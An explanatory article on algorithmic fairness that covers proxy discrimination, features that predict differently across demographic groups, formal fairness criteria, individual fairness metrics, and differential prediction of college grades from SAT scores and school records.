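# Features that mean different things in different groups, and proxy discrimination in decision models

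## What it means for a feature to predict differently in two groups

Banks, hospitals, universities, insurers and courts use statistical models to estimate things such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient will fall ill, or a defendant will commit another crime. Analysts build these models from the records of earlier people, and the estimates inform decisions about loans, treatment and release. Two problems recur. The same recorded fact can predict different outcomes in different demographic groups, and a fact that looks neutral can stand in for race or sex. Both problems often stem from opportunities that one group had and the other did not.

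A feature, X, is a recorded fact about a person, such as income or a test score, that the model uses to predict. X can also stand for a list of such facts. The outcome, Y, is what the model should predict. Y is usually 1 or 0 (repaid or not), so its expected value E[Y] is the probability that Y = 1. A protected attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts using in decisions. A group-blind model receives only X when it predicts, while a group-aware model also receives A and may weigh X differently in each group.

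Analysts often can't measure the outcome they care about, so they fit the model to a label, which is whatever was recorded in its place. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines an employer who wants to find good employees and uses "rarely late" as the label. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, that label counts against them even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Arrest records have the same problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that American police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same low-level offences, so a model of future arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend.

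### Level and slope

A feature has a group-dependent meaning when the same value of it goes with different expected outcomes in groups a and b. In symbols, for at least some value x:

E[Y | X = x, A = a] ≠ E[Y | X = x, A = b]

Psychologists worked with this idea long before machine learning took it up. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, whose work Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) describe in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, called a test biased for members of a group if one regression line for everybody gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for them. The usual check puts both groups into one equation, with A coded as 0 or 1:

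E[Y | X, A] = b₀ + b₁X + b₂A + b₃XA

If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, a given value of X predicts the same outcome in both groups. If only b₂ is nonzero, the groups differ in level. Their lines are parallel, and one group has a higher expected outcome at every value of X. If b₃ is nonzero, the groups differ in slope, and X predicts the outcome more strongly in one group. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, use these three versions of the equation to classify bias in admissions tests.

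Level and slope differences produce different errors. If two groups' lines differ only in level, a shared line's predictions are off in the same direction for everyone in a group. If the slopes differ, the two lines may cross, and the shared line's predictions are then too low for the steeper group's high scorers and too high for its low scorers. These errors can cancel out when averaged over the group, so a comparison of group averages may miss them.

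A group-dependent meaning does not require a faulty feature. Take a medical test that comes back positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, in both groups alike. Suppose that 30% of group a is ill and 10% of group b. A positive result then means a 77% chance of illness in group a and a 47% chance in group b. What differs is the base rate, the share of each group that has the outcome. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this situation label shift and show that A then remains informative about Y even for someone who already has X. (Whether it counts as a level or a slope difference depends on the scale. In odds, the gap between the groups is the same factor for a positive and a negative result. In percentage points it is about 30 for a positive result and 6 for a negative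 one.)

### What a group-blind model learns

Suppose now that the analyst withholds A. With enough data and a flexible enough method, a model that minimises squared error returns, for each value x, the average outcome among the people who have that value. Those people come from different groups. A share P(A = a | X = x) of them belongs to group a, and the average outcome in that share is E[Y | X = x, A = a]. Weighting each group's average by its share gives the average for all of them:

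E[Y | X = x] = Σₐ P(A = a | X = x) · E[Y | X = x, A = a]

This is the law of total expectation, and it holds for any accurate group-blind model, however complicated. Such a model can make two separate errors. The first is averaging, where the groups' expected outcomes differ and the model returns a blend that may be right for neither. The second is group inference, where the shares P(A = a | X = x) change with x, so a person's X is evidence about their group and the prediction shifts with that evidence.

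An invented lender can keep the two apart. Its only feature is whether an applicant has a savings account.

| Case | Savings account | Share from group a | Repayment in a | Repayment in b | Group-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging only | No | 50% | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Averaging only | Yes | 50% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Group inference | No | 20% | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| Group inference | Yes | 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% |

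In the upper two rows, the account predicts repayment three times as strongly in group a as in group b. It doesn't indicate group membership, because applicants with an account are split evenly between the groups, as are those without one. The model's prediction is off by five points for every applicant, though no feature acts as a proxy. In the lower two rows, the account doesn't predict repayment within either group, and the groups differ only in their level of repayment. The model still gives account holders a 12-point advantage, entirely because most of them belong to group a. A feature can therefore differ in slope between groups without being a proxy, and vice versa.

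The general rule follows from comparing two values of the feature, x and x′. Writing μₐ(x) for E[Y | X = x, A = a], and likewise for b, the change in the group-blind prediction is

Σ_g P(A = g | x) · [μ_g(x′) − μ_g(x)] + [P(A = a | x′) − P(A = a | x)] · [μₐ(x′) − μ_b(x′)]

where g runs over the two groups. The sum is the change within groups, averaged. The product after it is group inference, and it vanishes if either factor is zero. Correlation between X and A is thus not enough to distort a prediction. If the groups have the same expected outcome at every value of X, the weights in the mixture multiply identical numbers and drop out. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, reserve the term proxy discrimination for a price in which the inference does take place, though other writers draw the boundary of a proxy elsewhere.

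Who loses from group inference depends on the comparison. If half of the applicants in the lower rows have an account, the two groups are equally large, and the model predicts 76.4% repayment for group b on average. That is worse for them than the 80% a lender using no features would predict, but better than the 70% a group-aware model would predict. The individuals who lose most are those in group a without an account, for whom the model predicts 74% repayment when 90% of them repay.

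More data changes the form of the problem but does not remove it. When X is so rich that it nearly identifies the group, one of the weights in the mixture is close to 1 for almost everyone, so the model effectively stops averaging across groups. As Pfohl and colleagues note, the group-blind model then behaves like a group-aware one.

Comparing the two kinds of model also gives a rough test of whether the features mean the same thing in every group. If access to A improves predictions, they probably don't. When Pfohl and colleagues ran the comparison on US census survey data, including race and ethnicity improved predictions of enrolment in public health insurance for nearly all groups. The gains were smaller for predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000. How much an attribute matters can therefore depend on the outcome being predicted, even within the same population.

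### Where the differences come from

Four sources account for most of the cases.

- Channelled opportunities: if schools steer able pupils of one group away from a subject, a high grade in that subject no longer picks out the able pupils of that group as well as it does elsewhere.
- Unequal measurement: if teachers write weaker recommendation letters for equally able pupils of one group, as in an example from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, the same letter goes with different ability.
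- Omitted causes: if one group gets less academic advice or less demanding courses, and the model has no record of either, equal test scores can precede unequal grades.
- Real differences in how a cause acts: motivation, for instance, predicts achievement more strongly in some cultures than in others, according to research that Kizilcec and Lee (2020) cite in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*.

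Aguinis and Culpepper derive how such causes combine. Within a group, the observed slope equals the true slope times the reliability of the feature, plus a term for omitted causes. Reliability is the share of the variation in recorded scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. If both groups have a true slope of 0.5 and no omitted causes, but reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the observed slopes are 0.45 and 0.30, and a measurement problem looks like a difference in how ability affects the outcome. Channelled opportunities can affect any part of this expression, which is one reason why a difference in slope does not show what caused it.

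Their algebra also implies that a test that is equally noisy in both groups can produce a level difference when the groups' average true scores differ. Suppose both groups have a true slope of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8, with no omitted causes, and their average true scores are one unit apart. At the same recorded score, the expected outcome is then 0.1 lower in the group with the lower average, because luck is more likely to have raised a given recorded score in that group.

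Whether access to A helps depends on whether the bias is in the feature or the label. In the recommendation letter example, Kleinberg and colleagues observe that only a model with access to race can find that students from one group go on to earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. This correction relies on the grades being sound, because a model with access to A will fit any bias in the label more closely.

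### Definitions of fairness between groups

Several formal criteria address these problems. Let R be the model's score, an estimated probability that Y = 1, and let Ŷ be the decision, where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as granting a loan.

Fairness through unawareness asks only that the decision ignore A. Two people with the same features get the same decision d whatever their group:

d(x, a) = d(x, b) for every x

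Every group-blind model satisfies a rule against using the protected attribute, including the lender's model in the lower rows of the table. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach ineffective because of "redundant encodings", their term for ways to predict the protected attribute from other features.

Statistical parity looks at the results of the decisions and requires each group to receive the favourable one at the same rate:

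P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by selecting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages selected match. Second, when base rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one with Ŷ = Y for everybody.

Their own proposal, equalised odds, compares people who have the same outcome:

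P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1

At y = 1 the condition equalises true positive rates, and at y = 0 it equalises false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition at y = 1, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions. An imperfect one is harder to judge because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argue, error rates will differ between groups when the distribution of risk differs, even if the model captures each individual's risk accurately.

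Calibration within groups starts from the score. Among people with score r, a share r should have the outcome, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) = r

Sufficiency requires the equality between the groups, but not that both sides equal r. An accurate group-aware model is automatically calibrated within groups. A group-blind model generally is not if the features have group-dependent meanings. For example, of the account holders whom the invented lender scores at 86%, 90% repay in group a and 70% in group b. But calibration is a weak guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas.

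Two of these criteria, calibration within groups and equalised odds, conflict when base rates differ between groups, except in special cases. All of the criteria compare groups, whereas individual fairness requires similar treatment for people who are similar for the task at hand.

A model can fail group fairness criteria even if it neither averages across groups nor infers group membership. Lindholm and colleagues construct an insurance example in which claims depend on two permitted features and, given those features, do not depend on the protected attribute. The natural price is the expected claim, which depends on only one of the two features. This price violates statistical parity, equalised odds and sufficiency because both features correlate with the protected attribute. Sufficiency fails partly because claims vary in size. The other feature affects how widely claims spread around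 their average, whereas for a yes-or-no outcome the average determines the whole distribution. The other two failures cannot be explained this way, and they suggest that equal rates between groups and equal meaning of features are different goals.

Most of these ideas are older than the current literature. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace a version of statistical parity to Richard Darlington in 1971, equal opportunity to Nancy Cole in 1973 and equalised odds to Petersen and Novick in 1976. Work on the definitions then largely stopped without agreement on which to prefer, and Cole later called the results "ultimately disappointing".

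### The two legal categories

Discrimination law makes a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately burdens a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court applied the idea of disparate impact to a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most Black employees and had little relation to job performance.

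A group-aware model is open to a charge of disparate treatment because it uses A, even if it uses A to correct a biased feature. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the legal result in their example of the letters as "not entirely clear". A group-blind model avoids that charge but can still face one of disparate impact. Disparate impact is also broader than what Lindholm and colleagues call "indirect discrimination", which is group inference through the mixture formula. A court can find disparate impact in a rule that involves no statistical inference, as happened with the diploma requirement.

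## Talented students steered into different subjects

A rule that ignores group membership can fail badly when a feature has opposite meanings in two groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagine a minority whose culture steers its most talented students toward science and engineering and its less talented ones toward finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that wants talented people but knows only the majority's customs selects those who studied finance, and so picks the less talented members of the minority.

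The example has no numbers, so the ones used here are illustrative. Suppose that half of each group is talented and that everyone studies either finance or engineering. In the majority, 80% of the talented and 20% of the rest choose finance. In the minority, these shares are reversed. Half of each group therefore studies finance (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5), so an employer who hires every finance graduate hires half of each group and satisfies statistical parity exactly. The first two columns of figures below describe this rule. The last column shows what happens if the employer hires the minority's engineering graduates instead of its finance graduates.

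| | Majority, hiring finance graduates | Minority, hiring finance graduates | Minority, hiring engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Talented share of hires | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Hiring rate among the talented (true positive rate) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Hiring rate among the rest (false positive rate) | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Under the finance-only rule, a talented member of the majority is four times as likely to get the job as a talented member of the minority, so the rule violates equal opportunity. It also violates both conditions of equalised odds, because untalented members of the two groups have unequal chances too.

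Calibration within groups concerns the model's scores, which depend on the sizes of the groups. If 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, the 500 finance graduates include 360 talented people from the majority and 10 from the minority. An accurate group-blind model therefore gives each finance graduate a 74% chance of being talented, when the true figure is 80% in the majority and 20% in the minority. Because half of each group studies finance, this discrepancy comes entirely from averaging the two groups' rates.

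The employer has little reason to notice the problem, since 74% of its hires are talented and the best available rule would only raise that to 80%. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork likewise explains that a crude search for finance students is fairly accurate overall because the majority is so much larger. The rule harms the 50 talented minority applicants, of whom the employer hires 10 when it could have hired 40. The employer will also see in its records that minority hires tend to do badly. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and note that a firm can cause it without malice, just by picking minority members at random. The finance-only rule does worse than random picking, which would find talent half the time.

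If the two groups were equally large, the subject would have no predictive value for a group-blind model, which would score every applicant at 50%. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a lending version of this case, in which a feature is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. Without knowing applicants' groups, a bank sees a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, and if it needs better odds, it lends to nobody. A bank that knew each applicant's group would lend profitably to half of each group, so in this case blindness hurts both groups and the bank.

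Hiring finance graduates from the majority and engineers from the minority fixes all of this. Hiring rates and error rates match, and scores of 80% and 20% are calibrated in both groups. This works because the same share of each group is talented. If only 30% of the minority were talented and the steering stayed the same, the error rates would still match, but the employer would hire 38% of the minority and 50% of the majority. Of those hired, 63% from the minority would be talented, compared with 80% from the majority.

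The repair has drawbacks even when base rates are equal. The employer treats two finance graduates with identical records differently because of their group, which violates fairness through unawareness and, where the group is a race or a sex, invites a charge of disparate treatment. The 10 talented minority applicants who studied finance have the strongest complaint, because the employer now rejects them but would have hired them had they belonged to the majority.

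### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork and colleagues would ask whether those two finance graduates are really similar. Their definition of individual fairness starts from a metric d, which gives the distance d(x, y) between any two people for the task at hand. A decision rule M assigns each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. The rule is fair if

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

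where D measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: treatment may not change faster than people do. For a decision to hire or not, the simplest D (the total variation distance) is the difference between two people's chances of getting the job. If d(x, y) = 0.1, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points. The rule has to be a lottery, at least in part, because a sharp cut-off gives two nearly identical people on either side of it chances of 0 and 1.

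The metric comes from outside, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and is open to public challenge. The employer contributes a loss function L(x, a), the cost to it of giving person x outcome a. The best fair rule then solves

minimise E_x E_{a∼Mx} [L(x, a)] subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for all x, y

The objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, which are the probabilities in each Mx, so this is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. It always has a solution because treating everybody identically satisfies every constraint, but that is also a weakness. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) repeat an objection they credit to Fleisher, that a model with the same output for everyone passes the test and can still be clearly unfair.

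A regulator who knows about the steering could write a metric that puts majority finance graduates and minority engineers in one class, the strong candidates, and everyone else in another, the weak candidates. The distance is 0 between any two candidates in the same class and 1 between candidates in different classes. Hiring all the strong candidates satisfies the condition, but hiring only finance graduates breaks it, because that accepts some strong candidates and rejects others. The two finance graduates with identical records are now at distance 1, so the employer may treat them differently.

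The scale of the metric matters as much as who is close to whom. Suppose the regulator sets the distance between strong and weak candidates at 0.6, the difference between their chances of being talented. The employer may then no longer hire all of one class and none of the other. If rejecting a talented person and hiring an untalented one count as equally bad errors, the employer can do no better than a lottery that takes 80% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones. The lottery errs on 32% of applicants, compared with 20% for hiring every strong candidate and no weak ones, and 26% for the original finance-only rule. With this metric, the fair rule therefore makes more errors than the finance-only rule did. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that total variation needs a metric that puts very dissimilar people close to distance 1, and they offer another choice of D, based on ratios of probabilities,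 that is less sensitive to the metric's scale.

### When fairness to individuals brings parity

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with total variation as D, the hiring rates of two groups under a rule that is fair to individuals can differ by at most the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth spread over its members' positions in the metric, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels.

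This can be shown by pairing the members of one group with members of the other. Within a pair, the chances of getting the job differ by no more than the distance between the two people. The gap between the groups is therefore at most the average distance within pairs, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some fair rule produces a gap equal to that bound.

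Strong candidates make up half of each group of students. Under the regulator's first metric, each strong candidate can be paired with one from the other group at a distance of zero, and so can the remaining candidates, so every fair rule hires the two groups at equal rates. If strong candidates made up 50% of the majority but 30% of the minority, a fifth of each group would have to be paired at a distance of 1, and a fair rule could hire 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority.

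The theorem holds for a bad metric too. A regulator who doesn't know about the steering might put all finance graduates at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from all engineers. Half of each group is again in each position, so the Earthmover distance is again 0, and the finance-only rule satisfies the condition. Individual fairness with this metric permits the outcome that the example warns against. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) argues more generally that the definition protects people very weakly for some choices of features and metric. The "awareness" in the title of the 2011 paper has to be built into the metric d, and Dwork describes it in the interview as cross-cultural awareness.

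### Fair affirmative action

The groups may also be far apart under the metric. Dwork and colleagues consider a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Under a metric correlated with credit scores, everyone falls into one of two distant clusters. The lower cluster contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority, who make up 10% of the majority. A lender wants to show the upper cluster a better offer.

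Imposing parity as well as individual fairness forces the lender to show everyone much the same mixture of offers. Parity requires that minority members see the better offer about as often as majority members do. Individual fairness then requires the same chance for the majority people in the lower cluster, because they are similar to the minority members. Without parity, a lender hostile to the minority can replace the lower cluster's offer with an insulting one, which drives away most of the minority but only a tenth of the majority.

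Their proposal, "fair affirmative action", insists on parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition for pairs from different groups. The condition still binds every pair within the minority and every pair within the majority. The procedure has two steps:

1. Match each minority member to a distribution over majority members. The matches must cover the majority evenly, give similar minority members similar distributions, and keep the total distance as small as possible.
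2. Solve the linear program for the majority alone, with the losses on the matched minority members added in. Each minority member then receives the treatment of their matches.

Take again a majority that is 50% strong and a minority that is 30% strong, with strong candidates at distance 1 from weak ones. Strong minority candidates match strong majority candidates. To cover the majority evenly, another 20% of the minority must also match strong majority candidates, and they have to come from the 70% who are weak. The metric doesn't distinguish among the weak, so each has the same 2 in 7 chance of such a match. If the employer hires every strong majority candidate and no weak majority candidates, it hires every strong minority candidate and 29% of the weak minority candidates, or 50% of each group. Weak majority candidates have no chance, even though they are at distance 0 from the weak minority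 candidates who are hired. Dwork and colleagues show that if one takes the worst such breach for each minority member, the average is at most the average distance of the matching, here 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2.

In the interview, Dwork compares the approach to a Texas policy that guarantees the top students of each high school a place at a state university. Because the schools are segregated, choosing the top students from each school also chooses the top students from each group.

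A different defence of affirmative action changes the similarity metric d without relaxing the fairness requirement. On this view, d underrates potential that unequal access has left undeveloped, and the strongest members of the minority are in fact similar to the strongest members of the majority. This argument is easiest to make for the steered students, because the example stipulates that the groups are equally talented. With real groups, people disagree about whether that is true. Neither defence addresses who did the steering or whether it was wrong, which are questions for causal definitions of fairness.

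### The missing metric

The main objection to individual fairness is that nobody has the metric it requires for how similar two people are. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that defining one would require solving a non-trivial problem in fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people an "essentially contested construct" and criticises academic papers for playing this down.

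Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They reply that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores and formulas that combine grades with test results, and should publish them so that people can argue about them. They also suggest that machine learning could supply much of the metric within each group, while comparisons between groups may need human insight. I think the call to publish metrics is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of the steered students, which requires comparing an engineer from the minority group with a finance graduate from the majority. Dwork was blunter in 2016, when she told Quanta Magazine, "I don't think humans can agree on who should be treated similarly to whom."

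Later work has mostly tried to learn the metric from human judgments. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on an arbiter who answers many easy questions (is a closer to b or to c?) and a few hard ones that ask for a number. The method picks a reference person r and estimates d(x, y) as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|. By the triangle inequality, this estimate never exceeds the true distance, and an underestimate is safe because it only makes the fairness constraint stricter. Sorting N people by their distance from r takes on the order of N log N easy questions, and the method then needs far fewer hard ones. The main version assumes a single arbiter, or several who always agree, with no explicit biases and no inconsistent answers. The arbiter must also understand the domain, which in this example includes already knowing that the students were steered.

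Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, estimate the metric from answers to only the easy questions and allow for mistakes in those answers. They prove that their estimate converges to the true metric, and in their experiments a classifier trained to be fair under the estimate was about equally fair under the true one. But they generated the true metric at random and simulated the answers, so the experiments cannot show whether real people share a metric.

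Their method also assumes a Mahalanobis distance, √((x − y)ᵀK(x − y)), in which a fixed matrix K weights the differences between two people's features. With subject and group as the only features, no such distance can describe the steered students. If finance and minority membership are coded as 1 and the alternatives as 0, a majority finance graduate (1, 0) and a minority engineer (0, 1) should be at distance 0, and so should a majority engineer (0, 0) and a minority finance graduate (1, 1). Every other difference is a linear combination of the differences within these pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, −1), so K would have to make all distances zero. The analyst would need to add the product of subject and group as a third feature, just as a regression needs the term XA to pick up a difference in slope.

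Studies with real respondents have found that people disagree about who should be treated alike. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked 43 undergraduates which pairs of people a model should treat equally, instead of using a metric. Each student judged 50 pairs of defendants from Florida records on COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The students differed greatly in what they thought was fair and in how much accuracy a model would lose by following their views. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten annotators per group judge the similarity of Black defendants and, separately, of white defendants. Agreement was moderate, with kappa values of 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

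Shah calculates exactly how much further scores may have to move to meet two different standards instead of one. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. The other requires this only of the middle two. Either standard alone can be met without moving any score by more than 1/12, but meeting both requires moving some scores by 1/4. With n people, the largest move needed to meet both standards can reach n − 1 times the largest needed to meet either alone.

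Shah also found that shrinking every score toward 0.5 by a factor of ten reduced observed violations of the elicited standard from 22% to zero. This made the scores worse as probabilities and left every decision at the 0.5 threshold unchanged, so no defendant would have received a different decision.

Researchers also disagree about whether the metric may take group membership into account at all. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 participants pairs of defendants with similar criminal histories and opposite risk predictions. Adding race, sex or age to the descriptions made no significant difference to how often participants called the predictions fair. They argue, largely on legal and moral grounds, that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. Their argument about race uses two defendants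 who are identical in everything else but receive opposite scores. A metric that ignores race puts the two at distance 0, so the opposite scores count as unfair, whereas one that includes race might place them far enough apart for the scores to count as fair. If the steering in the 2011 example followed race, however, a metric that ignored race could not distinguish the minority's engineers from the majority's and would require the employer to treat them alike.

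## Test scores and school records in college admissions

The steered students are invented, but college admissions offer real data on the same problem, because a college sees its applicants' school records and later learns the college grades of those who enroll. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 17* (2026) recounts that people have argued about group differences in scores since the SAT, a US admissions test, appeared in 1926.

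### A simulated admissions office

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) simulated what a college loses by withholding race from its prediction model. They used a US survey that followed a national sample of teenagers from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000, and kept the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The features included school grades, courses, activities and scores on the survey's own tests in four subjects. The model predicted whether a student's college grade average would be below 2.75, as it was for 17.8% of the white students and 30.5% of the Black students.

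They compared three models. The race-blind model received only the features. The pre-processed model received the features after they adjusted each one so that its average was the same for Black and white students. The race-aware model received the features and race. The simulated college admitted half of the sample. It ranked Black and white applicants on separate lists, admitted applicants from the top of the Black list until it reached a target share, and filled the other places from the top of the white list.

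Kleinberg and colleagues report in their 2019 article on discrimination law that raising the target for the Black share of admitted students increased the share with low grades under every model. When 14% of admitted students had a grade average below 2.75, Black students made up 7% of those admitted under the race-blind model, 11% under the pre-processed model and 19% under the race-aware model.

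Because the lists are separate, adding the same amount to every Black applicant's prediction would not change their order. The models differ only in how they order applicants within each list. The blind model placed some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth, while the race-aware model placed the same students in the safest tenth. A college using the blind model would turn away strong Black applicants and admit weaker ones in their place.

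The blind model makes these mistakes because school records predict college grades differently in the two groups, and nine-tenths of the sample is white. Suppose that college performance is 0.4T + 0.2G for white students and 0.1T + 0.5G for Black students, where T is a test score and G is school grades, both in standard deviations from the average. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the blind model learns 0.37T + 0.23G, which is close to the formula for white students. It ranks a Black applicant with T = 1 and G = −1 above one with T = −1 and G = 1, with predictions of 0.14 and −0.14. The race-aware model reverses the order, with predictions of −0.4 and 0.4.

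A race-blind model can also rank applicants in the wrong order by giving extra weight to features that correlate with race, since these help predict an applicant's group. Pre-processing removes that distortion but still uses the same weights for everyone, which may be why its result lies between the other two.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses predictions, but not the predictions themselves. However many Black students a college wants to admit, its class will do best if it takes those with the highest expected grades. The college therefore needs the most accurate ranking whatever its target, and should meet that target by setting different cut-offs for different groups.

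The jump from 7% to 19% probably overstates how much better the race-aware ranking is. Half of the sample is about 2,370 places. If each student counts once, 19% of those places is about 450, or nearly all of the 469 Black students in the data, so the order in which they are ranked hardly matters. Given the same 19% target, the race-blind model would admit almost the same Black students. Its shared weights already suit the white students, so the share of its admitted students with low grades could not be far above 14%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore produce a large change in the Black share.

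### Overprediction and underprediction

Kleinberg and colleagues also imagine two applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT. One comes from New Trier, an affluent suburb of Chicago, and the other from Englewood, a poor neighbourhood with one of the city's highest homicide rates. They argue that the second student must have needed more effort and persistence to reach that score, and that a model without information on race and background has to treat the two applicants' scores as equivalent. This suggests that a shared model underpredicts how well disadvantaged students will do in college, but studies of college grades have mostly found that such models overpredict it.

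In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) applied her rule about shared regression lines to the SAT at three racially integrated colleges. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, she identified students' race from admissions records, a list of Black students from the NAACP, and class photographs. At two colleges in the East, she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At one in the Southwest, the shared line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which psychologists call overprediction. They call such a difference between groups differential prediction.

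Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, repeated the analysis with 223,858 students at 171 colleges. They worked for the College Board, which owns the SAT. The table shows the average of actual minus predicted first-year grades, in grade points, so negative numbers mean overprediction.

| Students | Predicted from school grades | Predicted from SAT | Predicted from both |
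|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| White | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Asian | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Parents without a high school diploma | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Men | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Women | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.09 |

Marini and colleagues consider these errors minor. When they used school grades and the SAT together, the error reached a fifth of a standard deviation for only one group, the 319 Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander students.

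National averages can hide large prediction errors at particular colleges. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) reanalysed College Board data from 176 colleges. The averages showed the familiar pattern, in which Black students earned grades 0.19 points lower than white students with similar records, and women earned grades 0.15 points higher than men. But many samples had errors of up to 0.25 points in either direction, and some had errors of 0.5 points for students with very high or low scores. At one college, Black and white students with the same reading score earned the same grades. At another, Hispanic students earned about 0.2 points less than white students at every mathematics score. At a third, the lines relating writing scores to grades had different slopes for Hispanic and white students and crossed near the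 average score.

Aguinis and colleagues conclude that differential prediction does not generalise across colleges, even after they allow for sample size and several other statistical artefacts. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems* (2021), which the College Board funded, reports that the long-observed patterns by race do generalise. These findings are partly compatible, because a pattern can hold on average while a fair number of colleges depart from it. When a college chooses a model, its own students' results matter more than the national average.

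Nobody has isolated the causes of overprediction. Noisy scores produce part of it when group averages differ. Marini and colleagues also list as possible causes unmeasured differences in early schooling, different experiences at college, differences in how strictly courses are graded, and affirmative action in admissions. Affirmative action could matter because researchers see college grades only for students who enrolled. If a college accepts weaker essays from one group, its students from that group may earn lower grades than others with the same scores, even if there would have been no such gap had every applicant enrolled.

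The grades themselves may also be biased. Kizilcec and Lee point to biased graders, unequal access to learning resources, and stereotype threat, the pressure people can feel when they risk confirming a negative stereotype about their group. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a university that is hostile to women, where a model trained on past records would predict worse performance for future female applicants. In such cases, a shared model may predict higher grades than the affected students receive and still estimate their ability correctly.

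Because of overprediction, blindness to race doesn't always hurt minorities. On these figures, adding race to a model that already uses school grades and SAT scores would lower the predictions for Black applicants by a tenth of a grade point on average. A college with a single cut-off would then probably admit fewer of them. Blindness to race helps Black applicants as a group there, though it still harms those whom the shared weights rank too low. Blindness to sex hurts women on average, because their predictions would rise if the model included sex. The simulation doesn't contradict any of this, because it ranks each group in a separate list, so raising or lowering all of a group's predictions equally doesn't affect its results.

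### The rival rules of the 1970s

A test that overpredicts Black students' grades is biased in their favour under Cleary's rule. Robert Thorndike, an educational psychologist, argued that fairness depends on how a college uses the scores, and that the college may need different cut-offs for two groups even when one regression line fits both. He wanted the ratio of applicants admitted to applicants who would succeed to be the same in each group. If 60% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants would succeed, a college that admits 40% of majority applicants should admit 20% of minority applicants.

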